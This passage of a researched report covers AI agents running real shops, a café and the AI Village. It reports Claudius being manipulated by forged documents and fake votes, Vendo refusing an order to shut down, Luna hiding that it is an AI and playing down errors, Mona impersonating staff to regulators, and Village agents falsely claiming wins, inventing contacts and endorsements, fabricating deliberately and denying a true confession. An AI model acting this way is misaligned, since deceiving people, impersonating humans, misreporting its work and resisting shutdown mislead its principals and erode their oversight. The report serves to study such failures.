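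Claudius also had no reliable way to check who people were or whom they spoke for. Lewis-Kraus reports in the New Yorker article *What Is Claude?* that employees in phase one made up their own discount codes, and that one got 100% off. Claudius judged the codes by what customers told it, whereas checkout software could compare them with a list of valid ones.

The same weakness ruined a vote that Claudius organised on what to call the new chief executive. Petersson recalled that one man claimed to be talking to Tim Cook, the head of Apple, and said Cook had agreed to count every Apple employee as a vote for the man's suggestion. Claudius gave the suggestion 164,000 votes. Another employee claimed that everyone in their part of Anthropic had voted for "Big Dawg", a name proposed by a colleague called Mihir, and then suggested changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius lost track of what the vote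 was about and announced that Mihir himself had become chief executive. Anthropic says the project's overseers had to take back control, while Petersson remembered the winner resigning the next day.

Long's forged documents worked on a version of Claudius that had been refusing ordinary requests. A document shouldn't add much to claims like these, since anyone can make an official-looking PDF in a few minutes. Cash may have accepted part of the forgery even while trying to verify it. It asked for confirmation from an "actual board member", but the only evidence that the shop had a board came from Long's documents. The people named in them were her colleagues, who used the same Slack channel and could expect free snacks if they said yes.

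The agents also made legal mistakes. An engineer at Anthropic asked whether Claudius would agree in advance on a price for onions in January. Cash responded enthusiastically and proposed a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere, and one side would pay the other the difference between the contract price and the market price. If the market price rose to $1.00, for example, the shop would owe the engineer $140. Cash cancelled the plan after another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts.

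Many human shopkeepers wouldn't know about the Onion Futures Act either, but they would probably notice that a snack shop has no reason to bet on the price of onions. The agents' failure to notice this was a bigger mistake than not knowing the law.

Claudius's response to shoplifting is better evidence of legal naivety. When an employee reported seeing people steal items, Claudius proposed sending the thieves a demand for payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then offered the employee a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When somebody else pointed out that it had no authority to hire, it replied that Cash would have had to approve the job offer anyway.

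The new procedures did little against most of these tricks. Claudius could look up a product's cost and delivery date, so a rule requiring it to do so improved its quotes, but it had no similar way to check whether a department had voted or a board had met. A better defence is to take some decisions out of the conversation. The payment links already do this in part, since Claudius can wait for payment before it orders, whatever the customer says. The software could also reject unknown discount codes and let only one authorised account set all prices to zero.

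Such limits would suit a real business, but they would make the shop a weaker test of the agent's own judgment. If the software prevents Claudius from giving everything away, a profitable month no longer shows that it can resist a persuasive customer.

### Training for helpfulness as a cause

Anthropic still suspected, as it had after phase one, that Claude's training to be helpful caused many of the problems. It compared the agents' business decisions to those of a friend who wants to be nice. This is plausible because a chatbot is nearly always right to agree when someone asks for a shorter version of an email, but agreeing to a customer's request for a lower price reduces what the shop earns on the sale. The customer is also in the conversation, explaining why they deserve a discount, while the owner's interests may appear only as a few lines in the prompt.

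The best-documented pricing mistakes mostly favoured the customer, which supports this explanation, because a shopkeeper that was merely confused about prices would overcharge about as often as it undercharged. Even Cash tended to favour customers, although its prompt pushed it hard to do the opposite.

Helpfulness can't explain all of Claudius's mistakes. When it passed up the lucrative Irn-Bru sale in phase one, it helped neither the customer nor the shop. Newer models are also better at holding to a price, even though they are still assistants. Petersson linked this improvement to heavier training with reinforcement learning. If he's right, developers may be able to make an agent less gullible without making it unhelpful. The most direct test would compare two versions of a model that differ only in their training for helpfulness, but neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs reports having done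 this.

### A second newsroom in 2026

Andon Labs let journalists test an agent again in 2026. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune tested Vendo, an agent whose job was to buy supplies for people attending the magazine's conference in Arizona. Andon Labs' technology runs on Claude, according to Fortune (2026).

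Vendo refused to supply edible insects, firearms or marijuana. One editor used Claude to forge a letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and said the request had official approval, but Vendo rejected that too. It also refused when a staff member told it to shut itself down and hand control to a human. Petersson joked about a self-preservation instinct, but if Vendo obeyed such requests, any customer could close the shop with one message. The refusal would be more worrying if the request had come from the people in charge of Vendo.

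The Fortune test doesn't show whether newer agents can withstand a persistent customer. The response to the forged letter looks like an improvement on the Wall Street Journal's machine, but that machine's agents also recognised a forgery at first and reversed that judgement only after more discussion. Lichtenberg doesn't mention anybody pressing Vendo for hours.

Vendo had more trouble with its ordinary work. When dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders. It wrote in its notes that it had bought items when it hadn't. It then rushed to order everything the night before the conference, and the delivery barely arrived in time. Petersson acknowledged that the agent does well with a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once.

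In the same interview, he said he didn't think humans could run the machine at Anthropic much better. He may be right about that shop, which Andon Labs had been adjusting for a year and whose customers had grown bored of tricking it. But Vendo had new customers and a deadline, and it almost failed to get a conference its supplies.

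## A San Francisco store and a Stockholm café run by AI

In April 2026 Andon Labs moved from vending machines to premises with rent to pay and staff to manage. It put an agent called Luna in charge of Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, and another called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. When an agent made a bad decision in an office shop, the owners usually lost some stock or a few hundred dollars. Bad decisions by Luna and Mona could also ruin an employee's day off, and in August Luna's poor memory played a part in how an employee lost their job.

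Observer reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on Luna's store at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and the goal of making a profit. Rent over the full lease totals $270,000, so the $100,000 could not cover it without substantial sales. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay.

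### What Luna did and what people did

People did more of the work at Andon Market than its website suggests. The site introduces Luna as the store's owner and credits it with every product, hire and design decision. The table is based mostly on NBC News' *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?*. The help with permits comes from SFist's reporting, and the arrangement for cancelled shifts comes from bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report.

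| | Luna | People |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Ordered internet, rubbish collection and a security system | Signed the lease, helped with permits |
| Money | Set prices, negotiated with suppliers, placed orders | Opened the bank account, capped spending at $100,000, approve large purchases |
| Staff | Advertised the jobs, interviewed about 20 applicants, chose two, sets shifts | Employ the workers, sort out their pay if Luna cancels a shift |
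| Design | Drew the logo and mural, found a painter | Painted the mural |
| Daily work | Takes orders by phone, checks camera stills, messages staff | Greet customers, restock, clean |

The work Luna did itself is still impressive. It researched the neighbourhood and chose a "slow life" theme of games, books and candles. Petersson told NBC News that earlier vending agents hadn't understood how close they were to bankruptcy and kept buying, while Luna seemed to have a better idea of how much money it had.

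It is hard to tell how much Luna depended on the people checking its work, because they may have stopped its worst ideas before anyone outside heard about them. Someone on Hacker News, a technology forum, asked for logs that separated Luna's decisions from human ones. Luna replied in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business* that it made dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asked "the Board" when a tool broke or it wasn't sure about strategy. Luna's own account can't replace those logs, particularly since it had told NBC News that it signed the lease.

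A clerk at the San Francisco store told IEEE Spectrum, in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), that he almost felt he was the one in charge, working alongside "an AI that has a checklist". He sometimes ignored requests from Luna, the AI manager, to check the back room because he didn't want to leave customers unattended. Luna also kept mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to pick it up. He still called Luna a decent manager and liked its flexibility about time off.

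### Candles, tea and an unstaffed weekend

The store opened on Friday 10 April, but Luna had forgotten to schedule anyone for the weekend. It messaged its new employees and got one to come in at the last minute, according to SFist. ABC7 New York's *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* reports that the gap in the schedule was three days. Backlund told the station that Luna later wrote a series of messages playing down the mistake.

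Luna also ordered too many candles. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes candles of all shapes, sizes and smells in a store with no price tags. To buy something, a customer picked up a telephone and told Luna what it was. An NBC News reporter had trouble buying a candle this way because it had no label.

When people asked Luna questions, it sometimes made up the answers. On a call before the opening, it told NBC News that it had ordered tea from a particular supplier and explained why the tea suited the store. A few minutes later, Luna emailed to say that the store didn't sell tea and that it struggled with inventing plausible details under pressure. Luna's phone voice came from a faster, cheaper Google model that gets confused more easily, and Petersson said the written system was much more reliable. But Luna made its claim about the lease in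 writing, and it also offered by email to visit an art supplier's studio in person. That offer is a mild case of identity confusion, although nothing suggests that Luna built a story around the confusion as Claudius had.

Luna deliberately avoided telling job applicants that it was an AI. It interviewed them with its camera off and told them only if they asked. When one applicant remarked that they couldn't see Luna's face, it replied that it was an AI and didn't have one. Luna told an Andon Labs employee that it hadn't mentioned being an AI in the job advert because this would confuse candidates and "likely deter good applicants". The mural's painter also didn't know at first that Luna was an AI, and told NBC News that the experience felt a bit like a scam.

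Luna left out that it was an AI because it judged that doing so would help it hire good people. A larger context window wouldn't have prevented this, since Luna already had that information. A more capable agent with the same priorities might be better at hiding that it is an AI.

Customers could still sometimes talk Luna into giving things away. Its first customer got a sweatshirt worth about $70 after mentioning that he might make a video about his visit. NBC News asked for a discount on the candle but didn't get one.

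### What the store would have to sell

Luna predicted a profit within three months. The founders thought this unlikely but hoped that newer models would eventually manage it, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By late April the store had lost about $13,000, according to bzh.life, but Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* gives that figure as the amount Luna had spent. In May, Observer reported that Luna estimated monthly costs of about $14,300 and revenue of $6,000 to $8,000.

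Luna had also calculated that the store needed about $500 a day in sales to break even. That is about $15,000 a month, close to the store's estimated costs, so the target is too low unless those costs include replacing the goods sold.

The next table is a rough estimate, not taken from the store's accounts. It uses the reported rent and the opening hours on the website, which total 56 a week. It assumes one person is on duty at $22 an hour and goods cost the store half their retail price.

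| Estimate | Per month |
|---|---|
| Rent (reported) | $7,500 |
| Wages for 243 hours (assumed rate) | about $5,300 |
| Rent and wages together | about $12,800 |
| Sales needed to cover them (assumed margin) | about $25,600, or $840 a day |
| Sales according to Luna, May 2026 | $6,000–8,000, or about $200–260 a day |

On these assumptions, sales would have to more than triple. The real target is probably higher because the estimate leaves out tax, electricity and the cost of running the model. Even with free labour, the store would need about $15,000 a month in sales to pay the rent, about twice its actual sales. Andon Labs chose the premises, so a human manager might well have lost money there too. The store lead also told a reporter in April that the staff weren't trying hard to sell: "We're just kind of seeing what goes right, what goes wrong" (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run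 store so you don't have to*, 2026).

In August the store had still not made a profit, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). When the clerk spoke to IEEE Spectrum about an hour into his shift, two people had come in. Both took free pins and stickers but bought nothing.

### The forgotten attendance policy

Luna can look at still images from the store's security camera. In the spring it noticed an employee using a phone during a quiet hour and tightened the staff handbook's rules on phones. Petersson told NBC News that this felt dystopian.

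One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and at times the store stayed closed for hours. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had lost track of it. Luna gave the employee warnings and arranged extra training, but took no action on the contract. Eventually Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its rules and then assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

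*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) also describes earlier trouble, based on Andon Labs' account. Luna once approved a trip to buy snacks with the company card, then withdrew its approval, but the employee went anyway. Another time, Luna told the employee to stop because nobody else was there to watch the store.

Andon Labs said that the handbook had mysteriously disappeared from Luna's memory. But Luna apparently found the rules once someone told it to look, so they were probably still on file. Early Claude models had similar trouble in Pokémon, where they wrote plenty of notes but seldom read the right one, and lost a few days in a cave as a result. At the store, Luna responded to an employee's lateness with warnings and training for months, and the employee lost the job soon after Luna rediscovered its own policy. After so much warning, the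 employee may have deserved to go, but staff can't tell what consequences to expect if the manager has forgotten the rules.

Petersson said a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner, so Luna's forgetfulness helped the employee for a while. He didn't think the case showed that an AI manager would be more ruthless than a person. He was more worried about future models, because developers increasingly train them to pursue goals ruthlessly.

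Barmann felt that people had led Luna to its decision, and the order of events supports him. A manager who is reminded of the attendance policy and then asked whether a late employee is still a good fit can fairly easily guess the expected answer. Andon Labs could test this by asking several copies of Luna the same question, with the same history except that only some copies get the reminder. If most of the copies without it recommended more training, the reminder probably changed Luna's decision.

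After losing an unreliable employee, Luna rushed to fill the vacancy and recommended a candidate who had missed the first interview and may not have been qualified.

SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) reported a difference in hourly wages, despite Andon Labs' promise that everyone at the store would get fair pay. With so few employees, the gap can't establish that Luna was biased, since experience or duties might explain it. But Luna set the pay in the job adverts, so the company could keep its promise only by checking what Luna offered.

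### Mona opens a café

Andon Labs began the Stockholm experiment in much the same way, by signing a lease and sending it to Mona, which at first ran on Google's Gemini. Mona turned the lease into a prioritized list of tasks, including registering the food business and paying a $13,000 deposit, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Mona also arranged the electricity and internet, got a permit for outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers and hired two baristas.

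Mona was more open with applicants than Luna had been. It stated in the first line of its job advert that an AI was doing the hiring, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). About 30 people applied, some with doctorates. Mona gave one of the jobs to Kajetan Grzelczak, who had four years' experience making coffee. It was less honest with officials. It posed as two Andon Labs employees in emails to the city's regulators. It impersonated an employee to apply for an alcohol licence, on the grounds that officials would give priority to a human.

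The café took in 44,000 kronor, or about $4,700, in its first two weeks. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the total includes both deals, they made up more than a quarter of it. The deals count in Mona's favor, but a café can't rely on getting such offers every two weeks.

Many early visitors may have come mainly to look. Newsbeast's *Καφετέρια στη Στοκχόλμη λειτουργεί με μάνατζερ την… τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, citing the news agency AFP, reports 50 to 80 customers a day in the first week. Backlund put that week's sales at 10,000 kronor. If the café opened every day, the average customer spent only $2 to $3.

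Mona's biggest weakness was ordering. It bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. According to the company's account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. It placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours. It also missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. One arrived at 5 a.m. and brought a barista in on his day off. Grzelczak displayed the strangest purchases on what he called a wall of shame.

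Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the limited context window. She explained that once an old order drops out of it, Mona completely forgets placing it (*Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, Landymore, 2026). That could account for the repeated orders, and perhaps for the 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. It doesn't account for the eggs or the canned tomatoes, which Mona ordered without thinking through what the kitchen could do with them. If the harness included a list of current stock and recent orders in every prompt, Mona would have less reason to buy more gloves, but Mona might still buy eggs.

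Even so, Grzelczak calls Mona a surprisingly good boss in Dagens PS's *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona*, and says he could speak freely and add his own items to the menu. But he told AFP that it sent messages late at night and didn't always handle leave correctly.

By the middle of May, sales since the opening had reached about $5,700, which suggests they slowed sharply after the first two weeks. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that the budget of more than $21,000 had fallen to less than $5,000, and that much of the money had gone on one-time set-up costs. Landymore blames needless supplies such as gloves and napkins, but these are cheap. If the $13,000 deposit came out of Mona's budget, it would account for more than half of the spending, and landlords normally return deposits when tenants leave.

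When Nextgov/FCW visited in June, a screen on the café's wall showed 18,486 kronor left from a starting sum of 300,000. The café had lost another 715 kronor before lunch that day. The starting sum was larger than the one reported in May, perhaps because Andon Labs had put in more money.

### How the café ran out of food

Andon Labs had by then switched Mona from Gemini to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to see how the new model would run the café. Grzelczak noticed that Mona now counted stock down to the box and asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns. But when the visitor from Nextgov/FCW asked for a cinnamon bun, Mona hadn't ordered any, and most of the menu was unavailable. It had also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff. This suggests that the new model supervised people more closely but didn't plan any better, though the evidence comes from only one barista and one visit.

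The café was still open in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that it had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days the cost of running the model matched or exceeded revenue. At an assumed 60 kronor each, ten purchases would bring in 600 kronor, far less than a barista's pay for a full day.

Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese account of the café that month, describes an empty display case. Over the summer, Mona had stopped ordering pastries and other fresh food because the café was throwing away unsold pastries. The only food left was a plastic-wrapped chocolate ball that keeps for a long time at room temperature. A barista said that office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for food and walked out, and that some said they would never come back.

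A hypothetical example shows the problem with this policy. If the café buys ten buns at 15 kronor each, sells six at 40 kronor each and throws four away, it wastes 60 kronor but still makes a profit of 90. If it stops ordering buns, it avoids the waste but loses that profit, as well as the coffee sales to people who would have bought a bun with their drink. It would do better to order seven buns instead.

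Mona may have missed this because it had no record of customers who left without buying anything unless a barista reported them, whereas discarded buns probably showed up in the stock records. A human manager behind the counter would notice disappointed customers within a day. The harness was partly to blame, but Mona could have asked the staff why sales were falling, and its June question about cinnamon buns suggests that it was able to ask such things.

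At a loss of 715 kronor a day, the balance on the screen in June would have run out in less than four weeks, long before November, so Andon Labs or somebody else has almost certainly added money since. This lets the company watch a failure develop over several months, but it also means that Mona doesn't face bankruptcy, the usual consequence of bad management.

### Research or publicity

Barmann writes that Andon Market has no clear purpose beyond marketing the startup behind it, and admits that his own coverage helps with that. NBC News reported a similar complaint from the mural's painter, who didn't want to do publicity for the lab or its investors. But Barmann also thought the store might be an early sign of what real businesses will do.

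Andon Labs answers that AI managers are coming anyway, and that it would rather run the first ones itself and monitor everything they do. Observer reports that the founders use what they learn to improve benchmarks. Petersson told NBC News that the company was only trying to provide information so that society could decide, not to make AI-run shops catch on.

However, Andon Labs does have a product to sell. In September it opened a waiting list for Pion, an agent that it says can run any company fully autonomously. It describes Pion as a research preview that will allow far more experiments than the company could run alone. In its profile on the website of Y Combinator, a startup investor that backed it, Andon Labs promises organisations with no humans in the loop and calls the safety that humans provide "a mirage". Luna's attendance policy fits poorly with that view, because people had to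 notice the problem, remind Luna of its own rule and check the decision.

The shops can be both research and publicity. Andon Labs has published many of its agents' embarrassing mistakes, which a company that wanted only flattering coverage would have kept quiet. But Backlund also told Observer that focusing on the failures hides how capable the agents are, adding, "And that's what we want to show." Anecdotes are enough for that purpose, but to judge how capable the agents are, outsiders would need full accounts and a record of every time a person stepped in.

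Publicity also distorts the results. Many people visited the café because an AI ran it, which probably raised sales in the first weeks and made the later fall look worse. A comparison with a human manager on the same street, with the same budget and some press attention, would help. Andon Labs could also have the two models take turns running the café for a month at a time, with the same menu and starting budget, and count how often each one ran out of food.

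## Several agents sharing public tasks: the AI Village

Luna and Mona each ran a business alone, and people caught some of their mistakes. In the AI Village, several agents share a chat room, so they can catch each other's mistakes or spread them. AI Digest, a charity that publishes demonstrations of what AI systems can do, opened the Village in April 2025. It gave four models a computer each and asked them to raise money for a good cause. The Village has run in public every weekday since. Staff set a new goal every few weeks at first, and about once a week by 2026.

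### Computers, memory and outside help

Each agent has a Linux computer with internet access and its own accounts for email, shared documents and code. As Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works*, the agent works from screenshots and can click, type, run commands and write in the chat. After every 40 actions, the harness prompts the agent to write down whatever it chooses to keep. The agent then starts afresh with its notes and the latest messages. When the notes get too long, it has to shorten them.

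The notes carry over from one goal to the next, and an agent can also question a second model that reads the old chat transcripts. Agents still forget important things. Binksmith says an agent will sometimes drop its Twitter account from its notes and never tweet again.

The agents worked two hours a day at first, three from July 2025 and four from October 2025. By June 2026 there were more than 15 of them, at a cost of about $10,000 a month. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, a 2026 essay by an outside observer, Kozobarich, gives figures of 27 agents and eight hours a day.

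Staff members now send one to four messages a week after announcing a goal. In the first months, viewers could also write in the chat. Some coached agents through bot-detection tests, and one offered to phone a venue. Others got agents to watch cat videos. The staff closed the chat to viewers in summer 2025, so results from before then include an unknown amount of human help.

The Village's harness is general-purpose, unlike the Pokémon harnesses. To check whether it was holding the models back, the staff ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 on a harness based on Claude Code, and over four months they noticed no major difference. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but a large handicap would probably have been obvious.

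### Raising money for charity

In just over five weeks, the agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International, which they chose first, and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, which they added later. Tekofsky wrote in *Season 1 Recap* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was clearly the best agent. It set up the first donation page, tweeted regularly and sent a press release. Reddit suspended OpenAI's o1 for being a bot, and GPT-4o kept pausing itself for reasons the staff couldn't work out.

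The donations are easy to verify, but the agents' reports were less reliable. GPT-4.1, which replaced GPT-4o, wrote incorrect accounts of what the others had done, and the staff eventually prompted it to go to sleep. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted an email thanking the donors and made up an address to send it to. A person had to explain that debugging wouldn't help because the address didn't exist.

The agents also duplicated each other's work. They kept several records of the donations and wrote so many planning documents that the staff urged them to do something else. They did not work out until day 35 that each of them had its own computer. They had apparently thought for weeks that they shared one.

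### Four online shops

From 26 June to 16 July 2025, four agents competed to make the most profit from online shops selling T-shirts and other goods printed to order. A staff member then checked the agents' accounts with Printful, the printing company, and announced the results in a message preserved in AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025).

| Agent | Profit | Revenue | Orders in the account | Orders the agent thought it had |
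|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | $126 | $564 | 24 | About twice as many |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $68 | $198 | 8 | No error reported |
| o3 | $39 | $111 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $22 | $106 | 4 | 0 |

Opus 4 had misread its sales page, while o3 and Gemini apparently hadn't looked at theirs lately. These mistakes went in both directions, so carelessness explains them better than boasting does. Other claims were more self-serving. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that it had sent emails to promote its shop and set up Instagram and Google pages, until a fan wrote to point out that none of this had happened, as Tekofsky describes in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*

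According to AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, Opus 4 falsely advertised a 38.5% "mystery discount". o3 tried the checkout and published an article saying that the discount didn't exist. o3 had an incentive to check because it was competing with Opus 4, an incentive that agents working on a shared goal may lack.

AI Digest's *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* presents Gemini's account of the contest alongside corrections from the editors. Early on, viewers posted invented news about the market for animal merchandise. Gemini replaced its design of a flowering neural network with one of a Japanese bear, and was the only agent to sell anything based on the invented trends.

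Gemini then concluded that its computer was failing. Two weeks into the contest, it published an article titled "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI". Its terminal had had one real fault, but the staff found that most of the "bugs" were Gemini clicking in the wrong place or filling in forms incorrectly. It had also emailed the helpdesk and ignored the reply.

Gemini's shop opened 13 days before the end, about a week before the plea for help, and its T-shirt went up with five days left. Yet Gemini wrote that it was "completely paralyzed" and was still racing to list the T-shirt with a day left. It had recorded its earlier failures as system errors in its notes, so it expected the next misclick to be a system error too. The same context poisoning trapped the Pokémon players, but Gemini's false belief was about its own ability to act.

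### A week of games

In August 2025, seven agents had three hours a day for five days to complete as many games of their choice as possible. Binksmith reports in *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* that they won none.

Two agents falsely claimed to have won their games. Claude Opus 4.1 said it had won Mahjong Solitaire, in which the player clears the board by matching pairs of tiles, but it had never matched a pair. Opus 4 said it had finished a game of Minesweeper with all ten mines flagged and the counter at zero, but the screen showed four flags and a counter at six. Binksmith's impression is that agents imagine success much more often than failure, although o3 and Gemini had failed to notice real sales in the shop contest.

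These claims can also mislead people who read about the Village later. AI Digest publishes a Claude model's summary of each goal with a warning that it may be inaccurate, and these summaries are much weaker evidence than the staff's own checks. The summary of the games week lists Opus 4.1 as the likely winner for finishing Mahjong. According to the summary of the shop contest, Gemini never listed a product, but Gemini had four orders.

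GPT-5 spent a day and a half on a spreadsheet of everyone's scores and the rest of the week playing Minesweeper, though it couldn't see the board accurately. o3 spent almost the whole week looking for another spreadsheet, which probably never existed. It had added the new goal to its notes but left the old tasks there, and kept treating them as current.

Gemini tried more than 19 games and abandoned most of them as broken. The staff had once told it to assume that it was making the mistake, and this worked while the instruction was at the top of its notes. After several rewrites of the notes, the instruction lost its meaning and Gemini went back to blaming bugs. A correction stored only in an agent's notes can evidently be lost even when the agent has accepted it.

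GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both finished Pokémon games using purpose-built harnesses. In the Village they had to read the board from screenshots and control the mouse themselves, so their results that week reflect those skills more than their ability to plan a game. Binksmith thought the most impressive performance was probably by Opus 4, which solved one of the six puzzles in the word-guessing game Hurdle. Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made some progress in 2048, where even random key presses can get a player quite far.

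### A contact list that never existed

In May and June 2025 the agents were trying to gather 100 people to celebrate a story they had written. o3 mentioned a list of 93 contacts that did not exist and told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look it up. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one with "Mailing-List-Export-93" in its name. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contents.

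Viewers repeatedly told the agents that the list had never existed, but they kept searching. Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the helpdesk. The agents also came to believe that their sign-up form had lost responses. A staff member told them this was wrong and suggested that one agent had made it up and all of them had then recorded it. His message is quoted in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025).

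A single agent can also invent a list and search for it. In a group, each agent that doubts the list finds it mentioned in three other agents' messages as well as in its own notes. These four sources look like confirmation, but they all go back to o3's first remark and are no better evidence than that remark alone. Searching for the list also produces more messages about it. The agents mostly took each other's statements at face value, which made the problem worse.

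The event still took place in a San Francisco park, and 23 people came. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky estimates that every agent lost more than eight hours to the list.

A rejection caused a similar problem that October. The agents had built a tool that helps people find out which benefits they qualify for, and the Claude models emailed charities to promote it. Only Heifer International replied, and it turned the tool down in separate messages to Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 told the group that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and that this counted as "social proof". Haiku 4.5 soon claimed that Heifer had adopted the tool. Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer was deploying it globally, even though its notes contained both the rejection and Sonnet's version.

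The group was only part of the cause. When the same agents promoted a puzzle game two weeks later, nobody supplied a false claim at the start, yet most of them were inventing users and endorsements within five to ten emails. The Claude models already tended to exaggerate, and the Heifer message led them all to repeat the same exaggeration. They tried to send about 300 emails across the two campaigns, but only a few dozen reached anyone because they had made up most of the addresses. The staff then told them to stop sending unsolicited email.

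Tekofsky's team later searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for deliberate deception and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did. The true number could be higher, since a model's written reasoning often leaves out what influenced the model.

Agents in a group can also persuade each other to doubt something true. Kozobarich describes a game in which some agents were secret saboteurs. Sonnet 4.5 accidentally confessed in the chat, Opus 4.5 noticed, and Opus 4.6 cited the message with its timestamp. Sonnet 4.5 insisted that the others had confused its private notes with the chat. Some agents couldn't find the message and began to doubt it, and Opus 4.5 apologised for spreading unverified information. The chat log could have settled the question, but the group gave more weight to Sonnet 4.5's confident denial.

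It is unclear whether a group achieves more than one agent. Tekofsky reports that in a few trials a single agent was typically about as effective as the whole Village. But when the staff repeated the games goal without a shared chat, agents stuck with the first game they found and scored lower than in the original contest, where they had copied whatever was working for others. Sharing seems to help when an agent can quickly test what it copies, as with a new game that shows a score within minutes. A claim that a contact list exists is harder to test, because no search can prove that the list never existed. This conclusion is tentative because the reports give no figures for these trials.

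### Repeating the fundraiser in 2026

On the Village's first anniversary, the staff set the charity goal again for a small team of newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents produced several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, and raised $510 for Doctors Without Borders, about a quarter of the 2025 total.

In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) doesn't conclude that the newer models were worse fundraisers. Most donors in 2025 were viewers, who could talk to the agents and help them. In 2026 viewers could no longer do this, and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. Partway through, staff also began requiring approval before agents contacted people who hadn't written to them first.

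The agents caused some of the shortfall themselves. They directed most of their promotion at other AI agents, which are unlikely to donate. On one small blogging site for agents, Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. The staff had tried to match the number of agents and hours, but they couldn't recreate the audience of 2025. Running the old and new models at the same time, with separate donation pages and equal publicity, would have been a fairer comparison.

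The new team also shared a false belief. It had found $232 on one agent's old donation page and mistaken this for the 2025 total, so it thought it had already broken the record. According to AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026), a staff member corrected this on day 378, twelve days into the goal. The agents changed their target immediately, and AI Village (2026) acknowledged the mistake in a post on a site for programmers. The agents handled this much better than the search for the contact list, although accepting a corrected figure is easier than giving up on a file that everyone remembers.

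Goals that old and new models pursued together are better evidence of progress. In a chess tournament in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches and Claude 3.7 Sonnet played eight. Opus 4.5 also made 18 exhibits for an online museum, while 3.7 Sonnet made eight. These figures measure pace more than quality, and the only checkmates in the tournament came from agents that used a chess program to choose their moves. Tekofsky also found that GPT-5.2 hadn't repeated o3's habit of abandoning goals for spreadsheets, and that Gemini 3 Pro kept going after setbacks that would have made Gemini 2.5 Pro despair.

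In June 2026 the staff asked newer agents to organise another event, this time with $1,000 and an experienced human organiser. AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026), a machine-written log, reports that more than 70 people signed up and 15 came. The agents still duplicated work. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a guide for the volunteers, and Gemini 3.5 Flash announced the same guide as its own. When a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera during the event, Gemini called it a utility knife, GPT-5.5 a piece of cloth or a strap, and Opus 4.8 a blank white rectangle.

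Made-up facts were still a problem a few weeks later, but the agents were now noticing when others invented them. When they competed to be the best assistant, they voted unanimously for Opus 4.8. The summary in AI Digest's *Compete to be the best AI Assistant!* attributes this largely to its reliability compared with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had repeatedly invented facts.

The staff have released more than a year of transcripts to researchers, which the companies behind most of the other demonstrations haven't done. Binksmith suggests using them to find out which agents overstate their success most often. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* advertises grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for such work.

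## Simulated vending businesses

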